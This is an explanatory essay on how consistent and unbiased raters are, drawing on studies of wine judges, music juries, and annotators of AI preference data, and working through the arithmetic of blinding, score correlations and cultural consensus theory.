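In a study summarised by UC Davis, most assessors were consistent because they gave clearly different wines widely different scores, not because they kept all their scores in a narrow range. Of these assessors, 64% separated red wines better than white ones. An organiser should therefore test raters on the kind of wine they will judge, since a good result with reds may not carry over to whites.

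In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analysed the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with one another, but about 10% of the judges gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random ones. This comparison between judges can't show that the 10% were inconsistent, because some of them may have had consistent but unusual tastes.

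### The index where correct answers exist

In two studies, Weiss and Shanteau used CWS to distinguish experts from non-experts. The index is attractive for assessing wine judges because it needs no correct answers. But without correct answers, researchers can't use wine to test whether the index picks out the better judges, so they tried it on two tasks where they could measure accuracy directly.

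In the first experiment, twenty college students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. The numbers disappeared from the screen after a few seconds, and the students had to give a quick estimate. Each problem appeared twice, so the researchers could calculate each student's CWS without using the right answers. They then ranked the students by CWS and by the average size of their errors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose CWS was far higher than anyone else's.

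In the second experiment, twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from several starting points between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers calculated the index from how far each ball travelled, without using the distance to the target or the ball's direction. The index's correlation with accuracy was higher this time, at 0.68.

These figures mean that an organiser who used CWS to pick the more accurate of two students would be right roughly two times in three, and about three times in four with two golfers. This is much better than guessing, and impressive for a measure that uses no information about the right answer. It is still far from a dependable ranking, and the golf figure comes from only twelve people.

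In the experiments, every student was trying to find the same sum and every golfer was trying to hit the same mark, so a student who separated the problems consistently was probably responding to the size of the numbers. We don't know what a wine judge is responding to. A judge who consistently gives darker reds higher marks will have a high index, as will the experts whose school taught them to reward heavy oak. Weiss and Shanteau recognised this problem, and regard a high index as necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

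This limit matters less if the organiser has asked about enjoyment. When a lay drinker reports how much she liked a wine, whatever gave her pleasure is relevant. If she consistently likes dark wines more, her ratings accurately reflect her taste. But if she likes a wine at noon and dislikes it twenty minutes later, she may have no settled taste in such wines.

### The wine trade's reply

People in the wine trade object that competitions test judges in strange conditions, since a judge may taste about 150 wines in a day and hardly anyone drinks or reviews wine that way. This is a fair objection to headlines claiming that wine experts can't taste, but it is a weaker defence of competitions, because they award their medals under these conditions. If judges are consistent with twenty wines but not with 150, organisers should give them fewer wines.

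The wine writer Alex Hunt makes a more fundamental objection in *Are wine tasters idiots?* (2013). He finds it strange to assume that wine criticism should be a repeatable, scientific process when nobody expects this of art, film or music critics. He adds that wine professionals already face much stricter tests of identification and knowledge than these critics do, and that many have passed tasting exams that cannot be passed by luck.

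An exam that asks a candidate to name the grape in a glass has a known answer, so a pass is good evidence of what Hume called delicacy. It doesn't show that the candidate's ratings are consistent. A taster could recognise a Pinot Noir every time and still give the same wine 85 points in one glass and 93 in the next.

A film critic who changes her mind after a second viewing may have noticed something she missed the first time, as Hume expected of his true judges. Counting every change of verdict as an error would therefore penalise critics for learning. But Hodgson's judges didn't know they were tasting the same wine again, so they can't have been reconsidering it. A test of poetry critics could allow for second thoughts by comparing their verdicts after the second and third readings instead of the first and second.

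There is also a practical reason why film critics are not tested this way. A critic will recognise a film she has already seen and can repeat her earlier verdict. An organiser can hide a repeated wine in a flight of 30 much more easily than a repeated poem. With poems, she has to wait long enough for people to forget them, and their tastes may change in the meantime.

Whether a critic needs to give the same verdict twice depends on how readers use it. If a review explains why a film is worth seeing, the explanation may be useful even if the critic would give four stars today and three next week. Medals and numerical scores come without an explanation, so a winery that gets 89 points instead of 90 has reason to care whether the same judge would have given 90 to another glass of the same wine.

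### How often people repeat their choices between AI outputs

Developers who train models on human preferences also rely on unexplained scores. They pay people, usually called annotators, to label text or choose between a model's answers, but seldom ask anyone the same question twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how far annotators agreed with themselves.

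The researchers also ran their own test. Sixteen people recruited online labelled 200 short pieces of text, for example as offensive or inoffensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. They changed their own labels 25.8% of the time, while different people disagreed with one another 33.3% of the time. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion between two annotators may therefore be each annotator's own inconsistency. The researchers had deliberately chosen texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so both rates would probably be lower for ordinary texts.

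People aren't obviously more consistent when they choose between AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

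When raters had first called one answer much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with only 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. It would make sense for stronger preferences to be more stable, but the samples are small, and the true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. In response, the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which somebody had expressed a preference. This test is cleaner, but it can't show how well the models predict people's choices between answers of similar quality, where taste may matter most.

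People can choose carefully and still repeat only 68% of their choices. Suppose a reader would choose poem A over poem B 80% of the time. She would pick A on both occasions 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and B on both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so she would repeat her choice 68% of the time even though she clearly prefers A. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this because it gives only the probability that she chooses A. In the earlier example, where one output scored a point more than the other and had a 73% chance of being chosen, a rater would repeat her choice only about 61% of the time, even if the model described her perfectly.

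The formula works less well if the rater has no preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite many survey studies, beginning with a 1964 study of political opinion, in which people readily answered questions on which they had no opinion. When asked the same questions months later, many gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One annotator saw this exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

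The researchers picked that case from 44 in which they already knew that the scores differed by at least 15 points, so we can't tell from it how often such reversals happen. In a wider count of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, each pair rated by the same person, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, or about 20%. Some of those differences may be reasonable responses to small changes in the exchange.

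Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold preferences between unfamiliar texts by secretly swapping their choices. After people chose between two texts, he presented the other text as the one they had preferred, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some may have had a real preference and forgotten which text was which, but an annotator who doesn't notice that her choice has been reversed probably didn't feel strongly about it.

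Consistency may also depend on what people are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and never moved by more than one point. Similarity is more descriptive than quality, which may explain why their ratings changed so little. An organiser whose raters keep reversing themselves on "Which is better?" could check whether they are more consistent on a narrower question.

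### Why the steadiest raters are not always the ones to keep

Developers who want to learn each person's own taste have good reason to check whether raters repeat their own answers before checking whether they agree with one another. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which tests whether robots can choose the actions that a particular person would want, doesn't count differences between participants as errors, because people may want different things from a robot. It assesses the quality of the answers by whether each participant gives the same ones again.

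But removing inconsistent raters can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

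The steadier annotators may have been consistent without seeing the danger more clearly. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look very consistent because her ratings have little room to vary, like those of the taster who gives every wine 15. Before discarding anybody, the researchers would need to check whether the steady annotators also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, as the CWS index requires.

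Experts can be inconsistent when they judge text too. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label what each episode did in the story, using seven labels such as "disruption" and "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions stayed much the same, but the labels often changed. Agreement between the reader's labels was 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The reader had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason.

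Three families of AI models did the same task and scored between 0.50 and 0.85. These scores alone don't justify replacing the expert with a model. The models repeated the task almost immediately in fresh sessions, while the expert waited weeks or months, so part of the gap comes from the timing. A model that gives the same label every time may also just be repeating a questionable reading.

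## Testing whether raters respond to the work or to what surrounds it

A wine judge who sees the labels can pass tests of consistency and discrimination while paying little attention to the taste. He will probably give a famous estate a high score and a supermarket wine a low score each time he tries them. To find out what he is responding to, an organiser can keep the wine the same, change one cue, and see whether his score changes. For example, she can pour one wine into two glasses and tell tasters that the first costs £8 a bottle and the second £40. She should vary which price comes first and use enough tasters for random variation in their scores to average out.

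If she wants to compare experts with lay people, she also needs to know how far apart each group rates the wines when tasting blind. Suppose the experts' blind ratings average 17 for A and 13 for B, while the lay people's average 14 for A and 15 for B, and a £40 label adds one point in both groups. The lay people will rate the two wines equally if she puts the label on A, but the experts will still rate A three points higher if she puts it on B. The same one-point effect matters more to the lay people's comparison because their blind ratings were closer together.

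### Colour and price in wine

In the best-known test of this kind, *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) gave 54 tasters a white and a red Bordeaux and asked them to list words for the smells. For each word, the tasters said which wine had more of that smell. A week later they received two glasses of the white wine, one of them dyed red, and made the same comparison for each word on their lists. They mostly gave the dyed wine the words they had used for the real red, such as raspberry and blackcurrant, and gave the undyed wine the words they had used for the white.

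These tasters were all undergraduates at the University of Bordeaux's faculty of oenology, the study of wine and winemaking. They presumably knew more about wine than most drinkers do, but they were not established judges. Later writers describe them differently. *Is Wine Fake?* (Alexander, 2022) quotes a newspaper article that calls them wine experts, *Visual cues can be deceptive* (Russo, 2024) calls them professionals, and *Getting More Out of Wine* (Smith, 2019) describes them as experts and novices. Morrot and colleagues tested no lay people for comparison, and they did not ask anybody how good the wines were.

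The task also gave colour an unusually large influence. Both glasses held the same wine, so a student who had to decide which one smelled more of raspberry had almost nothing except colour to go on. Alexander suggests that some students may have thought neither wine smelled like red wine but assigned the red-wine words to the red-looking glass anyway. The experiment shows that colour can determine the choice when the smells are the same, but not that it would outweigh a real difference in smell.

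The dye may not have been completely odourless either. Morrot and colleagues hid the colour and asked fifty other people to pick the odd glass out of three, which they did correctly in 120 of 300 trials. The researchers treated this as no better than guessing, which would give about 100, but people who were only guessing would get 120 or more right about one time in a hundred. We would expect this result if people noticed a difference in a tenth of the trials and guessed in the rest. A smell that faint is unlikely to explain why the students' descriptions changed so much.

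Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, ran a more informative version with 29 wine experts and 23 social drinkers in New Zealand. Each person chose two words for the smell of a Chardonnay and two for a Pinot Noir, then rated how strongly each word applied to several wines, including the Chardonnay dyed red. Everyone smelled the wines both in clear glasses and in black ones that hid the colour.

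The experts gave the dyed Chardonnay lower ratings on the white-wine words when they could see that it was red, but they still rated those words above the red-wine words. The social drinkers' ratings of the dyed wine did not change significantly when they could see the colour. Their average ratings for the two sets of words were within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, so they identified the smell too weakly for the colour to mislead them much. An organiser who compared only how much the ratings changed would conclude that the social drinkers were more reliable, although the experts described the wine more accurately whether or not they could see its colour.

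Alexander argues that fooling people with a false cue doesn't show that they can't taste. People combine what they sense with what they expect, and a red colour is normally excellent evidence that a wine is red. A fairer test of their ability hides the colour without misleading them about it. In *Olfactory specificity of red- and black-berry fruit aromas in red wines*, Pineau, Barbe and colleagues (2010) served red and white wines in dark glasses to expert assessors, who found that red- and black-berry aromas were, on the whole, more specific to the red wines. Even the Bordeaux team that dyed the wine reports that people who smell a wine without seeing it guess its colour correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

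Although the assessors could smell a difference, colour still affected their judgements. When Pineau and colleagues served red wines in dark glasses and then in clear ones, seeing the wine changed which berry aromas the assessors detected and how strong those aromas seemed. Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma*, found a similar effect when experts rated 48 undyed wines from around the world. When the experts could see the colours, their citrus ratings generally rose for white wines and fell for reds, while their dark fruit ratings did the opposite. The clear glasses always came second, so some of the change may reflect a second tasting, but that would not easily explain why the ratings for reds and whites moved in opposite directions.

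Price can affect how much people enjoy a wine as well as how they describe it. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they tasted what they believed were five wines at different prices. There were only three wines, two of which the researchers served twice at different prices. For example, they presented a $90 wine once at that price and once as a $10 wine. People said they liked the same wine more at the higher price, and the scans showed more activity in a part of the brain associated with pleasant experiences.

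The scans make it less likely that people were only pretending to like the expensive wine. If the price increased their pleasure, their ratings accurately reported how much they enjoyed the wine, but only when they had been told that price. Someone choosing wine for a wedding could not rely on these ratings, because the guests won't know the price.

Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, tested the effect of false prices on 140 people outside the laboratory. Tasters found a budget wine more pleasant when it was given a higher price, though without prices they found it as pleasant as two more expensive wines. Some training doesn't seem to prevent this kind of effect. Alexander describes an experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which people who had completed a wine-tasting course judged relabelled bottles by the label rather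 than the wine. Experienced judges may know even more about what a label is supposed to mean, which could make them quicker to doubt it or easier to mislead.

### Sight, reputation and playing order in music

In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay asked people to pick the winners of international piano competitions. They saw or heard six-second clips of the top three finalists, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In one experiment, novices picked the winner about 46% of the time from silent video, 29% from sound alone, and 35% from video with sound. Professional musicians did no better, with about 47%, 26% and 30%. Nearly all the musicians had said sound would matter most to their judgement.

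Tsay's participants were trying to match the decisions of juries who had both watched and listened, and those decisions are not correct answers about the playing. Pianists who play with more feeling may also move with more feeling, in which case someone watching a silent video could pick up a visible sign of good playing. Tsay's results therefore do not establish that the original juries chose winners by their looks. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to pair one sound recording with two different videos and see whether its ratings changed.

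Six seconds is also very little music, and three finalists in a major competition may sound almost identical for that long while one of them is obviously swaying more than the others. In *Sight-over-Sound Judgments of Music Performances Are Replicable Effects with Limited Interpretability* (2018), Mehr, Scannell and Winner reproduced Tsay's result with her materials, but it did not hold up consistently with other performances. They argued that it couldn't support a general claim that people judge music mainly by sight. Tsay's experiments give an organiser a reason to find out whether appearance influences her own jury, but she can't use them to estimate how large that influence is.

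For violinists, the name of Antonio Stradivari, who made the most famous old Italian violins, is a cue to quality. In *Player Preferences among New and Old Violins* (2012), Claudia Fritz and colleagues tested whether players prefer old violins without that cue. In a dimly lit hotel room, 21 experienced violinists wearing modified welding goggles compared three new violins with two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. The researchers put scent on the chin rests to hide the smell of old wood. Thirteen of the players said they would most like to take home a new violin, and the least popular of the six was a Stradivari.

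Critics objected that a hotel room was a poor place to judge a concert instrument. In a second study, in 2014, Fritz and colleagues gave ten soloists more time with twelve violins, some of it in a concert hall. Six soloists chose a new violin, and the group did no better than chance at guessing which violins were old. Listeners in a third study, published in 2017, also preferred the new violins on average and couldn't reliably tell them from the old ones. The researchers tested only a few instruments, so we can't conclude that new violins are generally better. But if old Italian violins were as clearly better as their reputation suggests, expert players should have noticed the difference without seeing the instruments.

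The order of performance can also mislead raters. In the final of the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, twelve pianists play two a night in an order decided by lot. Ginsburgh and van Ours examined eleven of these finals in *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003). Pianists who played early tended to rank lower, although a random draw would not consistently give weaker pianists the early places. One possible reason is that every finalist plays a concerto written for the occasion, which the jury is still getting to know on the first night.

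Ginsburgh and van Ours then used the draw to study how a high rank affects a pianist's career. A lucky place in the order can't make someone a better pianist, so if it helps his career, it presumably does so by improving his rank. They found that a higher rank led to more success later, regardless of how well the pianist played. A pianist's later career is therefore not an independent check on the jury, just as lasting fame isn't one on Hume's true judges.

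*Expert Judgment versus Public Opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2005) compares national finals in which expert juries chose a country's song for the Eurovision Song Contest with finals decided by public vote. A song's place in the running order affected the results in both, but it had less effect on the juries. The paper concludes that experts are better judges of quality, though its evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the juries were less affected by something irrelevant.

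In a wine-tasting experiment by Mantonakis and colleagues, by contrast, knowledgeable tasters were more likely than others to favour wines at the beginning and end of a sequence (cited in Bodington, 2023, *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*). So expertise doesn't always protect people from order effects. Giving each taster the wines in a different order is an easier remedy for the organiser than choosing the right group of tasters.

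### Other people's verdicts

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed how much people's choices can change when they see what others chose. They set up a website, later known as the Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

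The researchers randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how many times others in that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, then developed separately. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random grid. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made other visitors' choices much easier to notice.

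When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, especially when the songs were listed in order of popularity. Different songs also became popular in different worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came 26th in the independent group, whose members couldn't see the counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The independent group's favourites rarely did very badly elsewhere, and its least favourite songs rarely did very well, but within those limits luck could make a large difference to a song's rank.

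Someone who saw only the world where "Lockdown" came first might have taken its hundreds of downloads for hundreds of separate opinions, when many listeners were partly copying earlier ones. The independent group's ranking shows only what one group of young people liked, so it isn't the true order of quality either, but they chose without being told what was popular.

The experiment had no expert group, so it doesn't show whether critics would have followed the counts less. Critics do read each other's reviews, though, and five experts who taste together may follow the most senior one much as Brandon follows his audio guide. If they do, the organiser can't correct for it by averaging their scores.

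### Whether a person or a machine made it

Language models have made it easy to test whether authorship affects ratings, because researchers can show people the same text and change only its supposed author. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025), Zhu and colleagues gave raters passages written by people and by AI. The raters couldn't tell them apart without labels, but they clearly favoured passages labelled as human, even when the researchers had secretly swapped the labels.

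In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took literary passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in many styles, and had a language model write its own versions. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge the passages with no authorship labels, true labels or false ones. The labels moved people's preferences towards the supposedly human version by about 14 percentage points and the AI models' preferences by about 34 points, so on this evidence, replacing human raters with a model would increase prejudice about authorship.

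Ratings of pictures show a similar pattern. In *Bias Against AI Art Can Enhance Perceptions of Human Creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued art less when they believed AI had made it, even if they said they couldn't tell it from human work.

These experiments weren't designed to compare trained critics with ordinary readers and viewers, so we don't know which group the labels influence more. Experts might rely on the label less because they attend more closely to the text, or more because they care more about who wrote it, particularly if they write for a living. An organiser could find out by showing both groups the same poems under both labels. As with the dyed wine, she would also need to check how well each group distinguished good poems from bad ones without labels.

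### When a cue is part of what people value

Whether a cue that changes a rating is a bias depends on what the organiser asked the raters to judge. If the organiser wants to know which pianist sounds best on a recording, the pianist's appearance is irrelevant. But a concert audience watches as well as listens, so a jury asked to choose the best concert performer would miss part of what it is supposed to judge if it sat behind a screen.

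Provenance in art is a harder case. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius declared *The Supper at Emmaus*, a newly discovered painting, to be a masterpiece by Vermeer. After the Second World War, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren revealed that he had painted it. The picture itself had not changed, so anyone who had admired only its colours and composition had no reason to rate it lower. But many people had also admired it as the achievement of a seventeenth-century painter, which it was not. That achievement was part of what they were rating, so lowering their rating would not be prejudice. A reader who values a poem partly because a person meant it can likewise argue that it is not prejudice to rate the poem lower when it is labelled as AI-written.

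This defence works only for people who value a work's origin. Somebody who says that a poem labelled "AI" has clumsier rhythms than the identical poem labelled "human" is mistaken about the rhythms. The organiser can separate the two responses by asking one question about rhythm and imagery and another about how much the reader would like to own the book. If the label changes only the second answer, she has learned something about what readers value. If it also changes the first, the label is affecting how they read.

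A cue can also be useful evidence without being part of what people value. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers on the price experiment, argues in a Caltech article that it makes sense for people to combine what they sense with other information, such as price, because more expensive wines are often better. This is reasonable for a drinker deciding what to expect from a glass, but it is a bad habit in a judge, because a buyer who sees both the score and the price will count the price twice. If a judge gives a wine 86 blind and 90 knowing that it costs £40, the buyer may think the higher score justifies the price, even though knowing the price raised the score.

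The same applies to other people's verdicts. A rater who starts with the most popular wines adds little to what the organiser already knows, though this may be a sensible approach for a drinker with no time to taste all forty.

### How to blind a rating, and what it costs

An organiser who wants ratings of the work alone can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the question, and list everything the raters could learn that has no bearing on it, such as the maker, the price or the last judge's score.
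2. Hide those things from the raters and from anyone who serves or speaks to them. Use identical glasses for wine, and the same typeface and layout for texts.
3. Give each rater a different random order, and have everyone rate alone before any discussion.
4. Ask the raters afterwards to guess what they were not told. If they guess the maker far more often than chance, the blinding has partly failed.
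5. To measure a cue's effect, show it to a random half of the raters and compare the two halves.

The last step needs no deception if the cue is true, though a true price can't show the effect of a false one. Researchers have often used false prices, but people who learn they were lied to may not believe the organiser next time. *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) describes a way to measure the effect of price without deception, by having people choose between pairs of wines and say what they would pay.

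Blinding is rarely complete. In Nguyen and Durner's study, the experts found a surprising amount of red and dark fruit in three oaky Chardonnays served in black glasses. The researchers suspect that the experts smelled oak, inferred that the wine was red, and then rated the fruit they expected in a red. Literary critics may likewise recognise an author's style. Bodington points out that judges at the California State Fair score wines on forms that give the grape, vintage, alcohol and sugar, so it is debatable whether they are judging blind at all.

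The form includes those details because some standards apply only to wines of a particular kind, and a judge who doesn't know the kind can't use them. Smith recalls a famous quarrel over the 2003 Château Pavie, from the Right Bank of Bordeaux. The critic Robert Parker scored it in the high nineties, while Jancis Robinson thought it flawed, largely because it was untypical of the region. They described the wine in much the same terms. An organiser who hides the region stops judges from favouring a famous name, but also from making Robinson's objection. She could tell them the region and hide the producer, so that the estate's reputation couldn't affect their scores, though the region's still could.

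Blind ratings may also predict ordinary enjoyment less well, because most people drink wine from a bottle they can see and read books with the author's name on the cover. A restaurant that wants to know what its customers will enjoy should test the wine with the label and price they will see. A competition that awards medals should hide the label and price from its judges, since its medal will also influence later drinkers.

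## Estimating who is competent from agreement alone

If raters who can't see the labels or confer still give high scores to the same wines, they are probably responding to something in the wines. An organiser can measure this consensus by correlating the scores of each pair of raters and averaging the correlations. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, put the average for experienced judges at 0.34. This means that when one judge scores a wine well above his usual mark, another will on average score it about a third as far above hers, after adjusting for how widely each judge's scores vary. Professional Bordeaux critics agree more closely than this.

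At a famous blind tasting in Paris in 1976, a mostly French panel compared Californian wines with some of the best wines in France, and Californian wines won both the red and the white tastings. The judges agreed less about the reds, where the average correlation between judges was 0.16, than about the whites, where it was 0.44. The figure for the whites is the average of the correlations in *Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) for all 55 pairs of the eleven people who scored them.

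The average correlation for the whites is suspect. Two of the judges have a correlation of 1.00 with each other and almost identical correlations with everyone else. Two people scoring ten wines separately would hardly ever match so perfectly, so one may have followed the other, or somebody may have miscopied a column of scores. Leaving one of them out lowers the average only to 0.41, but Bodington also mentions a report that the judges discussed the wines while scoring them, so some of the agreement may have come from the conversation.

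Competitions may agree with each other even less than individual judges do. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), Hodgson compared the results of wines that had entered several competitions and found an average correlation of 0.11 between competitions. Of the wines that entered more than three, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those also received no award at another competition.

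Competitions should agree with each other more than individual judges do, because averaging a panel's scores evens out some of its members' inconsistency. If individual judges' scores correlate at 0.34, the average scores of two panels of four should correlate at about 0.67 (4 × 0.34, divided by 1 + 3 × 0.34). The correlation between competitions should be lower than that, because medals are cruder than average scores and wineries don't usually pay to enter their worst wines. But these two things alone seem unlikely to bring it down to 0.11.

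### Separating shared taste from private taste and wobble

Raters whose scores correlate at 0.34 may have different tastes, or they may have similar tastes and apply them inconsistently. An organiser can separate the two by having every rater score everything twice. The correlation between a rater's own two rounds gives the stable share of the variance, and the rest is inconsistency. The correlation between different raters gives the share due to shared taste, and subtracting it from the stable share leaves the share due to private taste.

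Suppose judges' scores correlate at 0.34 with one another's and at 0.50 with their own when they score the same wines again. Shared taste then accounts for 34% of the variance in a judge's scores, private taste for 16% and inconsistency for 50%. Inconsistency is the organiser's main problem, so she should collect more scores for each wine. If the judges' scores correlated with their own at 0.90 instead, private taste would account for 56% of the variance, and more scores from the same judges would only confirm that their tastes differ. She might do better to publish each judge's scores separately, so that drinkers could follow the judge whose taste resembles their own.

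Hönekopp used repeated ratings in this way in a 2006 study of facial attractiveness and found, over three experiments, that private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. Researchers had tended to think that people largely share their standards for faces, partly because they relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable the average of a group's ratings is and rises with the size of the group. If thirty people's ratings correlate with one another at only 0.25, alpha is still about 0.91, so an average can be very reliable while describing few of the individuals well.

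The balance also depends on what people are rating. In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed much more in their ratings of faces and natural landscapes than in their ratings of buildings and artworks. This makes it harder to find the best judges of paintings by looking for agreement, since a person who departs from the average rating of a painting may simply have a strong private taste.

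### Working out competence from yes-or-no judgements

Anthropologists have long faced a version of the organiser's problem. A researcher new to a village who asks which illnesses are contagious doesn't know what the villagers believe, or which of them know the local beliefs best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the answers alone. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare this method, called cultural consensus theory, to working out the answer key to an exam while marking it.

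Suppose the organiser shows her raters a series of wines and asks of each one, "Does this deserve a medal by the standards of the trade?" The theory gives each rater a competence, D, which is the probability that he knows the answer. When he doesn't know, he guesses, and is right half the time. Two raters will always give the same answer if both know it. If either of them is guessing, they will match half the time. The proportion of wines on which they agree, m, is therefore

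m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to

2m − 1 = D₁D₂

The left-hand side is their agreement corrected for chance. It is 0 if they agree on half the wines, as two people tossing coins would, and 1 if they always agree. She can't work out each rater's competence from one pair, because a product of 0.64 could come from competences of 0.8 and 0.8 or from 1 and 0.64. With three raters, she has three products and three unknowns.

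| Raters | Agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| First and third | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Second and third | 0.68 | 0.36 |

To find the first rater's competence, she multiplies the two products that include it and divides by the one that doesn't. The other two competences cancel out, leaving D₁² = 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.36 ≈ 0.853, so D₁ is about 0.92. The same method gives about 0.69 for the second rater and 0.52 for the third.

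She can now estimate the answers by giving more weight to more competent raters. A rater with competence D is right (1 + D)/(1 − D) times as often as he is wrong, which is about 25 times for the first rater, 5.5 for the second and 3.2 for the third. If the first says that a wine deserves a medal and the other two say it doesn't, the odds that it does are about 25 to 17.6 (5.5 × 3.2), a probability of about 59%.

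These competence estimates depend on small differences in agreement. If the raters judged only 25 wines, one more match between the second and third would raise their corrected agreement from 0.36 to 0.44. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) therefore offers a test of whether raters differ in competence, which the organiser could run before rewarding some and dismissing others.

With more than three raters there are more pairs than unknowns, and no set of competences will fit every pair exactly, so a computer looks for the set that fits best. Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions, which gave 820 pairs of students. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The method also got 39 of the 40 answers right, and it still got 37 right with only four students,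 two strong and two weak.

The method assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that raters answer independently, and that each rater's competence is the same for every question. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that it tolerated fairly large differences in difficulty between questions. It is much less robust when people don't share an answer key, and they say it isn't meant for individual preferences. An organiser could therefore use it for "Does this deserve a medal by the standards of the trade?" but not for "Did you enjoy this?"

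The method can also fail on questions that do seem to be about shared beliefs. When Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town which of 27 illnesses were contagious, they largely agreed, and the method estimated their average competence at 0.82. When she asked which illnesses needed hot or cold medicines, no single answer key could explain the replies, even among the half of the group who seemed to agree best. The town apparently had no common view on that question.

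Romney and colleagues suggest that the assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between raters is much below 0.3. They had yes-or-no answers in mind, so this is only a rough guide to scores out of 20. By that guide, experienced wine judges, with an average correlation of 0.34, barely meet the threshold, and the judges of the red wines in Paris fall short of it.

### When the raters have two tastes

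Assuming a single answer key is risky when a panel mixes experts with lay people. Suppose any two of five lay raters agree on 80% of the wines, two experts agree on 90%, and a lay rater and an expert agree on 50%, the same as chance. Corrected for chance, agreement is 0.6 between two lay raters, 0.8 between the two experts, and 0 between a lay rater and an expert.

The organiser's software will run a factor analysis to find patterns of competence that could have produced the table of agreement. It gives each pattern an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement the pattern accounts for. In a case this simple, a group's eigenvalue is its size multiplied by its corrected agreement. The eigenvalue is 5 × 0.6, or 3.0, for the lay pattern and 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, for the expert pattern.

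Cultural consensus theory uses the larger pattern of agreement as the answer key. Each lay rater therefore gets a competence of 0.77 (the square root of 0.6), and each expert gets 0. Although the experts agree with each other more than the lay raters do, they appear to be guessing, so their votes get no weight.

If the organiser had recruited five experts and two lay raters with the same tastes as before, the eigenvalues would have been 4.0 for the experts and 1.2 for the lay raters. The experts' estimated competence would then have been 0.89 and the lay raters' 0, even though the only change was how many of each group she invited.

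A researcher can often tell when raters don't share one answer key by dividing the largest eigenvalue of their agreement matrix by the next largest. If they do share one, the largest should be several times the next. Researchers commonly require a ratio of at least 3, and *N of questions*, a set of notes on the method, gives a minimum of 4.

| Panel | Largest eigenvalue | Next largest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
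| 5 lay raters, 2 experts | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 experts, 2 lay raters | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 20 lay raters, 5 experts | 12.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 experts, 2 lay raters | 8.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

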